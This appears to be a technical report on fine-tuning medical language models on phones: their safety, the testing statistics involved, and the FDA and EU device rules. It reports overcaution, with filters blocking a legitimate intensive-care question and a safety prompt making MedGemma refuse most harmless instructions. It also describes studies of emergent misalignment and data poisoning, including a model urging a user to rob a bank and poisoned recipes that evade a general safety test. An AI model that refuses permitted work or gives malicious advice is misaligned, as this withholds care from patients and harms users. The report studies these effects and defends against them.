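| Llama Guard 3 1B | 98.6% | 7.4% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 3.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 98.5% | 5.3% |
| OpenAI moderation service | 46.0% | 0.2% |

The false-alarm rates are uncertain because the paper's appendix gives 6.4% for Llama Guard and only 1.3% for ShieldGemma. The first three filters would still interrupt legitimate work. For example, Llama Guard blocked a question about how intensive-care staff can keep sedatives from suppressing a patient's breathing.

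Blocking also removes useful help. With Llama Guard as a filter, Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers to only 0.1% of the questions, but its score for safe, informative guidance fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100. Without the filter, the model usually explained its refusals and suggested a safer course, whereas the filter returned a standard refusal. Someone in a crisis who asks about an overdose may need the advice that was lost.

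### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

Harmful training data can affect a model's answers on subjects the data don't cover. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in one subject at a time, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, June 2025). The resulting models also gave malicious or illegal advice on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. One model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Training on correct answers did not have this effect.

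The OpenAI team traced much of the behaviour to a pattern of activations it calls a "toxic persona". The pattern is normally active on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models safer. Fine-tuning on wrong answers probably strengthens this pattern because the pattern makes those answers more likely, and other harmful behaviour comes with it.

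Fine-tuning can also cause misalignment in small models and through small adapters. According to the OpenAI team, Turner and colleagues produced the effect in 2025 in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights, and with a rank-1 adapter on a single matrix. A model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers remained coherent.

Later studies reproduced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which used the same training settings as Turner and colleagues, lists relationships, gender roles and politics among the affected subjects. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a model fine-tuned on medical data gave misaligned answers in 360 of 1,344 tests outside medicine (26.8%).

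A small number of bad examples can misalign a model during fine-tuning. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained rank-32 adapters for models with 1 to 14 billion weights on up to 5,900 examples of bad advice about careers, education or cars. On a 7-billion-weight model, 5% of the career examples, or about 295, caused about as much misalignment as the whole set. Training once on 1%, or 59 examples, did not, but repeating the most influential 1% for the usual number of updates produced most of the effect. A model fine-tuned on a phone with several passes over a few records could therefore be misaligned by a small number of very bad ones.

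Including correct examples in the training data can limit the harm from incorrect ones. When the OpenAI team mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared once 25% of the 6,000 examples were wrong. When 5%, or 300, were wrong, the team found no misalignment with its standard test, although the toxic pattern was already more active.

Diluting bad training data with harmless data may not solve the problem, even if the model then passes a safety test. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on harmless recipes mixed with fish recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient. When up to 30% of the recipes were poisonous, the models gave no misaligned answers to general questions but gave some to questions about fish or the sea. If a hospital's bad records all concerned one drug, a general safety test might miss the damage in the same way.

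These experiments mostly used deliberately wrong advice generated by a language model. Ordinary clinical records contain mistakes, but probably not thousands of consistently harmful answers. The risk is greater if someone adds bad examples on purpose, or if a clinic trains a model on advice that nobody has checked.

### Choosing safer training data

Even advice from real doctors can be a poor example for a patient-facing assistant to learn from. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rated only 27.7% of about 100,000 answers from an online consultation service as relatively safe. The criteria also covered overconfident diagnoses and stigmatising language, so the remaining answers were not necessarily wrong.

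The team's remedy, published in November 2026, uses 25,000 safe answers that clinicians had reviewed to select training examples. A program trains a model on these answers together with 25,000 candidates of mixed quality, each with an adjustable weight. It lowers the weights of candidates that the model continues to predict badly, on the assumption that they fit poorly with the safe answers. An extra term stops a few examples from receiving nearly all the weight. The program then keeps the 80% of candidates with the highest weights for fine-tuning.

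A language model judged the fine-tuned models' answers to risky questions from patients. The shares of safe answers were:

| Candidates used for fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All 25,000 | 57.3% | 79.8% |
| A random 80% | 62.9% | 81.8% |
| The selected 80% | 69.3% | 85.6% |

Scores for general medical answers also rose slightly. But nearly half of Llama's safety gain appeared when the team left out a random fifth of the data. The team used a single random seed, so chance may account for part of the differences. The gains are measured against ordinary fine-tuning, not against the original models.

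The proportion of safe data had a larger effect. In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues mixed unscreened medical answers with a safety set of the reviewed and selected examples. Raising the safety set's share from zero to half increased Llama's safe answers from 38.0% to 55.6% and also improved its medical score. With the safety set alone, safe answers reached 74.7%, but medical quality fell slightly. Selection and fine-tuning together took seven to eight hours on one 32 GB gaming card, not counting the clinicians' time.

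### Restoring refusals without retraining

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, repaired models after fine-tuning. Their method, SPECTRA, also dates from November 2026 and has three steps:

1. Run harmful and harmless requests through the original model and subtract the average activations of the second group from those of the first. This gives a direction *r* associated with refusal.
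2. Run harmful requests through the fine-tuned model and find the output directions that are most active. A matrix Π keeps only the part of an output that lies in these directions.
3. Replace selected weight matrices *W* with *W* + α*rr*ᵀΠ*W*, where α sets the strength of the repair.

If a matrix originally produced the output *h*, it now produces

*h* + α(*r*ᵀΠ*h*)*r*.

Suppose *r* is (1, 0), α is 0.5 and Π leaves the outputs unchanged. The repair then changes the output for a harmful request from (2, 1) to (3, 1), and the output for a harmless one from (0.1, 1) to (0.15, 1). It strengthens a signal that is already present, which fits the finding by Cao and colleagues that fine-tuned models still contain the information needed to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

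After the repair, the share of harmful medical requests that succeeded fell from 28.8% to 11.6% for a medical Llama 2 model and from 20.0% to 5.4% for a medical Gemma 2 model. Scores on two sets of medical questions did not change. Refusals of harmless instructions rose by at most 0.3 percentage points, but these were general instructions, so the test does not show whether the repaired models would refuse a doctor's legitimate question about a dangerous drug. Chhabra and colleagues also had to choose the strength of the repair separately for each model.

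The effects of bad training may be easy to reverse in some cases. The OpenAI team took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, which almost eliminated misaligned answers. Fine-tuning on 120 correct health answers instead reduced misaligned answers to 0.5%. The team did not show that this works for a model trained on bad medical advice.

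### Two training runs, two safety scores

Safety scores, like individual answers, can change from one training run to the next. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned each of their open models five times, changing only the random seed, and tested each resulting model on 440 unsafe requests. After four passes over one dataset, a 1-billion-weight Llama model complied with 73% of the requests in one run and 82% in another. Some of this difference came from randomness in the answers, since repeated tests of a single model also gave different scores.

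Cao and colleagues removed sampling randomness by always taking the model's most probable next token. Runs that differed only in their seed still varied in harmful compliance by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. In four of 40 combinations of model and dataset, some runs crossed the study's threshold for weakened refusals and others did not. A hospital that tested only one of these runs could have approved a fine-tuning recipe that produced an unsafe model with a different seed.

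Software can make training repeatable, but each doctor's phone holds different records, and new ones arrive every day, so the resulting adapters will still differ. Every new adapter therefore needs its own safety test, with enough cases to detect a dangerous decline.

### Remedies that fit on a phone

Adding safe examples is the easiest remedy to use on a phone because it needs no new software. If safe text made up half the training tokens, fine-tuning on 300 notes on an iPhone would take nearly three hours instead of the 84 minutes estimated earlier. A short corrective run of one pass over 120 answers of 200 tokens each would take under five minutes, but it is unknown whether so few answers would be enough for a small medical model.

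The data selection method of Shi and colleagues should run on a server because it needs thousands of reviewed answers and an additional training run. A phone with a few hundred notes also has little data to select from. A hospital could do the selection once and send the safe examples to its phones.

SPECTRA needs only forward passes and some matrix arithmetic. Rounding could erase its small changes to a 4-bit base model, but the added term is the product of one column, α*r*, and one row, *r*ᵀΠ*W*, so it is a rank-1 LoRA adapter. A phone could store it beside the existing adapter without changing the base model. Chhabra and colleagues tested SPECTRA on models with 7 and 9 billion weights, but not on a phone.

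A filter with 1 billion weights would take about 0.6 GB at 4.5 bits per weight, so it could run alongside a 3-billion-weight model on a recent phone. A safety reminder in the prompt takes almost no memory, but in the robot test, Nakao and Takemoto found that it lowered the average violation rate of the 17 least safe models only from 90.1% to 84.6%. It also made the smaller MedGemma refuse 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%.

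A phone could also screen each new adapter with the probe from Cao and colleagues. The hospital would train the probe once on the original model, and the phone would then check how far apart the probe still places harmful and harmless requests just before the model answers. This needs one forward pass per request and no judge. Screening 576 requests, the number in the study's test set, at 50 tokens each would take less than six minutes even at the iPhone's training speed. Within each model family tested, the probe ranked fine-tuned versions fairly well by how much their refusals had weakened. The probe does not measure whether the medical advice is correct. The smallest model in the study also had 8 billion weights, more than most phones can train.

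## Medical device law and a model that keeps changing

Regulators approve a medical device based on tests its manufacturer has already run. On-device fine-tuning changes the model after those tests and produces a different version on each phone. Even equally accurate versions can give different answers, as the phone-trained and server-trained film adapters did on 7.8% of questions. Device law lets manufacturers plan some changes in advance, but a model that retrains itself every night is a difficult case.

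### When a language model is a medical device

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, so the same Llama file can be part of a device in one app and not in another. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote in a 2026 discussion paper that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices" (quoted in Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026).

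In 2016, Congress excluded some software that helps doctors make decisions. The current guidance on this exclusion is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued in January. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and an overview by the training organisation CITI Program describe four conditions, all of which the software has to meet:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
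- It works with medical information, such as patient data and trusted clinical references.
- It supports a health professional's decision instead of driving it.
- The professional can understand the reasons for its recommendations.

The last condition is hard for language models to meet, because a model can write a convincing reason for a diagnosis that may not reflect how it reached the diagnosis. Software that advises patients or their carers is generally a device, because the exclusion is for tools used by professionals. A separate exclusion covers apps that encourage a healthy lifestyle and have no connection to disease, which probably includes most of the step-count advice on the students' phones.

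The January revision left this mostly unchanged. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA kept many of its existing policies.

### Locked and learning models

A locked model keeps the weights it had when the regulator approved it, though it may word its answers differently each time. A continuously learning model updates its weights automatically after release. According to Healthcare Dive, all AI devices on the US market were locked when the FDA completed its first guidance on planned changes in December 2024.

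Many arrangements fall between these two. For example, a manufacturer might retrain a model once a year, have staff check it and send the same version to every customer. By contrast, a phone updates a nightly adapter automatically and separately for each user.

### The three parts of a change control plan

In the US, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve future changes together with the device by submitting a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan should contain a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an impact assessment. The FDA kept these three parts in the current version, issued in August 2025.

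The guidance is not binding, but a company must follow its approved plan. If the company departs from the plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can have it seized.

Suppose an app advises patients with heart failure on whether to call their clinic. Every night, each patient's phone trains an adapter on that patient's entries about weight, symptoms and medicines.

**The description of changes** would state that only the adapter's weights change and that the phone updates them automatically every night, separately for each patient. The company would have to explain why patients need different versions, for instance because their normal body weights and symptoms differ.

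It would also need a measurable target. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms while keeping its detection of real emergencies within a fixed margin of the original. The heart-failure app could aim for fewer unnecessary calls, provided the share of urgent cases it recognises falls by no more than one percentage point.

The FDA recommends that a predetermined change control plan cover a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Learning from whatever a patient writes is not a specific change, so the manufacturer would need to limit the automatic updates, as the FDA suggests. The app must also keep its original purpose, so the manufacturer could not use the plan to add medicine dose suggestions, even if the adapter learned to make them.

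**The protocol** has four components:

| Component | What the company would have to specify |
|---|---|
| Data | Which entries the phone trains on, who decides what the right advice was, and which cases it uses only for testing |
| Retraining | What starts a training run, how many passes it makes, and how it avoids fitting a few entries too closely |
| Evaluation | The test cases, the pass mark and the statistical method |
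| Updates | When the new adapter takes effect, what patients and clinics learn about it, and how the company monitors it |

The data component is hard to satisfy on one phone. The FDA wants test cases to represent the intended patients and generally to come from several sites that did not supply training data. One patient's diary cannot provide that, so the company would have to supply the test cases. The diary also lacks reliable correct answers to check the model against. If a patient recovered without calling the clinic, the advice to wait may have been right, or the patient may have been lucky.

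The FDA expects each new version to be compared with both the original device and the latest version. Comparing only with the latest version could hide a gradual decline. If the test allowed each night's adapter to recognise one percentage point fewer urgent cases than the one before, the app could lose 30 points in a month and still pass every test. When an adapter fails for a reason the company cannot resolve, the company has to record the failure and keep the adapter out of use.

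Users also need current information about how the device performs. With 1,000 patients, nightly training would create up to 365,000 adapters a year, each with its own performance.

**The impact assessment** covers the benefits and risks of each change, how changes affect one another, and their combined effect. For the heart-failure app, the risks include weakened refusals and memorised patient data. Because the adapter learns from one patient, it may also learn to treat weight gained slowly through fluid retention as normal and stop warning about it.

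If each night's training starts from the previous adapter, the company has to assess a chain of hundreds of changes. Training from the base model each time would simplify the assessment, but the phone would have to keep the old entries and process more text every night.

The FDA's closest example to on-device fine-tuning is software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer retrains the model for a group of patients at particular sites and checks the new version against patient outcomes. The manufacturer's plan for changes covers this local retraining, but if it has to use a different standard for the correct answers, it needs a new submission. The company in this example has clinical data from many patients, whereas a phone has one patient's records. The FDA will consider plans for fully automatic changes, but it advises companies to discuss them with the agency first.

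### What the FDA has cleared

The FDA is not known to have cleared any language-model device that retrains itself after release. The closest case is UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. The FDA cleared it in December 2025, and the company describes it as the first cleared software device with patient-facing language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

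Patients can report their blood glucose, meals and symptoms to UpDoc by voice or chat. According to the company's summary, published with the clearance letter from the FDA (2025), UpDoc's instructions depend solely on a protocol set by the patient's healthcare provider, so the language model does not choose the dose.

UpDoc has a change control plan, but the published changes do not include retraining a model. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists new insulin products, additional languages and new ways to enter data, among other changes. All must leave the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose. The summary refers to six categories of change but lists only five, so its account of the plan is incomplete.

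An exception elsewhere is difficult to rule out. The FDA warned in a July 2025 copy of its list of AI devices that the list was incomplete, and said it was still looking for ways to label devices containing language models. Public summaries also leave out most of what companies submit.

### Rules that the FDA is still considering

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is not guidance and does not change policy. It proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong answer would be. The heart-failure app could rank high because patients often cannot check its advice. According to Innolitics, the FDA would also count sending everyone to the emergency department as harmful, so an app could not pass by always advising patients to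 seek help.

The proposal most relevant to a changing model is to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies might repeat the original tests regularly or have clinicians review a sample of real answers. Innolitics, which helps companies get devices approved, strongly supports this. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more cautious because the FDA has been reluctant to make such trade-offs. Lenz also notes that under current quality rules, a design change triggers new testing after release, but a generative device may change continuously.

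Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that manufacturers would have to evaluate the finished device, not just the foundation model inside it. For the heart-failure app, the finished device includes the patient's adapter, so good results for the base model would not be enough. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the process would inform future guidance.

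### The European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is class IIa or higher. Class IIa normally requires assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. The regulation has no equivalent of the broad US exclusion for decision support.

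Hospitals can avoid much of this for devices that they make and use themselves. Article 5(5) still requires such devices to meet the general safety and performance requirements, and it sets further conditions. The hospital has to:

- work under a suitable quality management system
- justify why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs well enough
- document the design, production and performance of the device, and publish a declaration about it
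- review experience from clinical use and correct problems
- keep the device within its own legal entity and not produce it on an industrial scale

A model fine-tuned on a hospital workstation for the hospital's own doctors could qualify for the exemption for devices used only within health institutions. Giving the adapter to a separately owned hospital would break the exemption's conditions, which is a problem for federated training. An app that patients use on their phones at home is also harder to fit into the exemption.

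The EU's AI Act adds a second set of rules. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if the device needs a notified body's assessment. A device that meets the hospital exemption does not need this assessment, so it seems to fall outside this high-risk category as the Act is worded.

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance do not count. This exemption resembles the FDA's change control plan, but device law still separately requires the manufacturer to have a notified body approve changes that could affect safety.

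Providers also have to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns later. The heart-failure app could create one if it trained on its own past advice.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these high-risk rules to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this until 2 August 2028 at the latest. Hospitals should plan for the earlier date unless they have confirmed that the delay is law. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed removing medical devices from most of the Act's direct high-risk requirements.

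### Who is responsible for the modified model

Under the EU rules, a hospital's responsibility depends on what it changes and for what purpose:

| What the hospital does | Who is responsible for the device |
|---|---|
| Uses a company's app that trains within its approved plan | The company |
| Fine-tunes an approved device outside that plan | The hospital, if the change may affect compliance or alters the intended purpose |
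| Fine-tunes an open general model for diagnosis or treatment | The hospital, with fewer duties if it meets the exemption |
| Fine-tunes an open model for purely administrative text | Nobody under device law, as long as the model has no medical purpose |

In the second and third cases, the hospital can also become the provider under the AI Act if the system is high-risk. Downloading a model under an open licence does not make its developer responsible for a medical use the hospital has chosen.

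The Medical Device Regulation makes an exception for someone who adapts a marketed device for an individual patient without changing its purpose. The exception could arguably cover an adapter trained for one patient, but it would not cover a doctor's personal adapter, which affects the care of many patients.

US rules exempt licensed practitioners from registering as manufacturers if they make or alter devices solely for their own practice. It is less clear whether the exemption would cover a large hospital that distributes adapters to its staff.

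*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that US provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for generative AI devices because developers are best equipped to evaluate them. That argument is weaker for on-device fine-tuning, because the developer chooses the training method but never sees the patient's data or the finished adapter. The clinic knows the patient but usually lacks the expertise to test a model.

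### Why a safety test needs about 300 cases

Suppose a model makes a serious error with probability *p* in each test case, and the cases are independent. The probability of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, this probability has to be at most 5% when *p* is 1%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1.

The test therefore needs 299 cases without a serious error. If one error occurs, it needs 473 cases in total to support the same conclusion. Smaller tests show much less:

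| Cases without a serious error | Error rate that the test can rule out |
|---|---|
| 10 | above 26% |
| 36 | above 8% |
| 100 | above 3% |
| 299 | above 1% |
| 2,995 | above 0.1% |

Doctors in Erlangen rated ten letters, and the typical user in the film-tagging test had 36 records. Even a long history may be too short, because the phone cannot use the same records for training and testing. A patient with 359 notes, the median in the study of US emergency visits, would have only 60 left for training after 299 were set aside for testing. Those 299 notes would also provide less evidence than 299 independent cases, because notes about one patient resemble each other.

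Even a good model can fail such a test. A model with a true error rate of 0.1% would make at least one error in 299 cases about 26% of the time. Nightly testing also gives unsafe adapters many chances to pass. If every new adapter had an error rate of exactly 1%, about one in 20 would pass.

Running the test on a phone would take too long. The 4-billion-weight MedPsy model was measured at 105 seconds per answer, so 299 answers would take 8.7 hours. They would use about 152 kJ, nearly three times what the iPhone 17 Pro's battery holds. Someone would then have to grade the answers, which would take a clinician about five hours per adapter at one minute each.

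### Four ways to approve a changing model

The regulator could approve the training method and the automatic checks instead of each adapter, as a change control plan allows in principle. The manufacturer would run the method on many realistic patient histories and test the resulting adapters. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs produce an unsafe adapter, it would need 299 runs, none of which produced an unsafe adapter. Testing each adapter on 299 cases would produce 89,401 answers to grade, which is feasible only with an automatic grader that clinicians have checked. The result would apply only to patients whose records resemble the test histories.

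The manufacturer could test each adapter centrally before release. The phone would send the adapter to the manufacturer's servers, which would run the test and approve or reject it. This solves the problems of time and battery life, but the adapter may contain patient information, so data protection law could apply to the transfer. It also requires an internet connection, which some clinics lack. A shared set of test cases may also miss errors that occur only with one patient's unusual history.

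If an adapter fails a test or causes a problem, the phone can switch it off and revert to the base model. This is quick, and the FDA asks manufacturers to consider a plan for restoring an earlier version. But someone has to notice the problem first. If 1% of answers contained a serious error, a patient who asks two questions a day would encounter one about every 50 days, and might not recognise it. Switching off the adapter also does nothing about advice the patient has already followed. The base model has to be safe enough for approval on its own, and the patient loses whatever benefit the adapter provided.

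A developer could limit the adapter to helping the app understand how the patient describes symptoms, and leave fixed software to decide whether the patient should call the clinic. UpDoc similarly separates conversation from dosing, although its published plan does not include a learning model. Keeping the adapter small is not enough, since even a rank-1 adapter can make a model give harmful advice. The fixed software would need to show its instruction word for word, so that the model could not change "call today" to "call if you feel worse". The adapter could still misread a symptom and pass the wrong information to the software. The restriction also removes much of the reason for training on medical records, because the model could no longer use what it learned to improve the medical decision.
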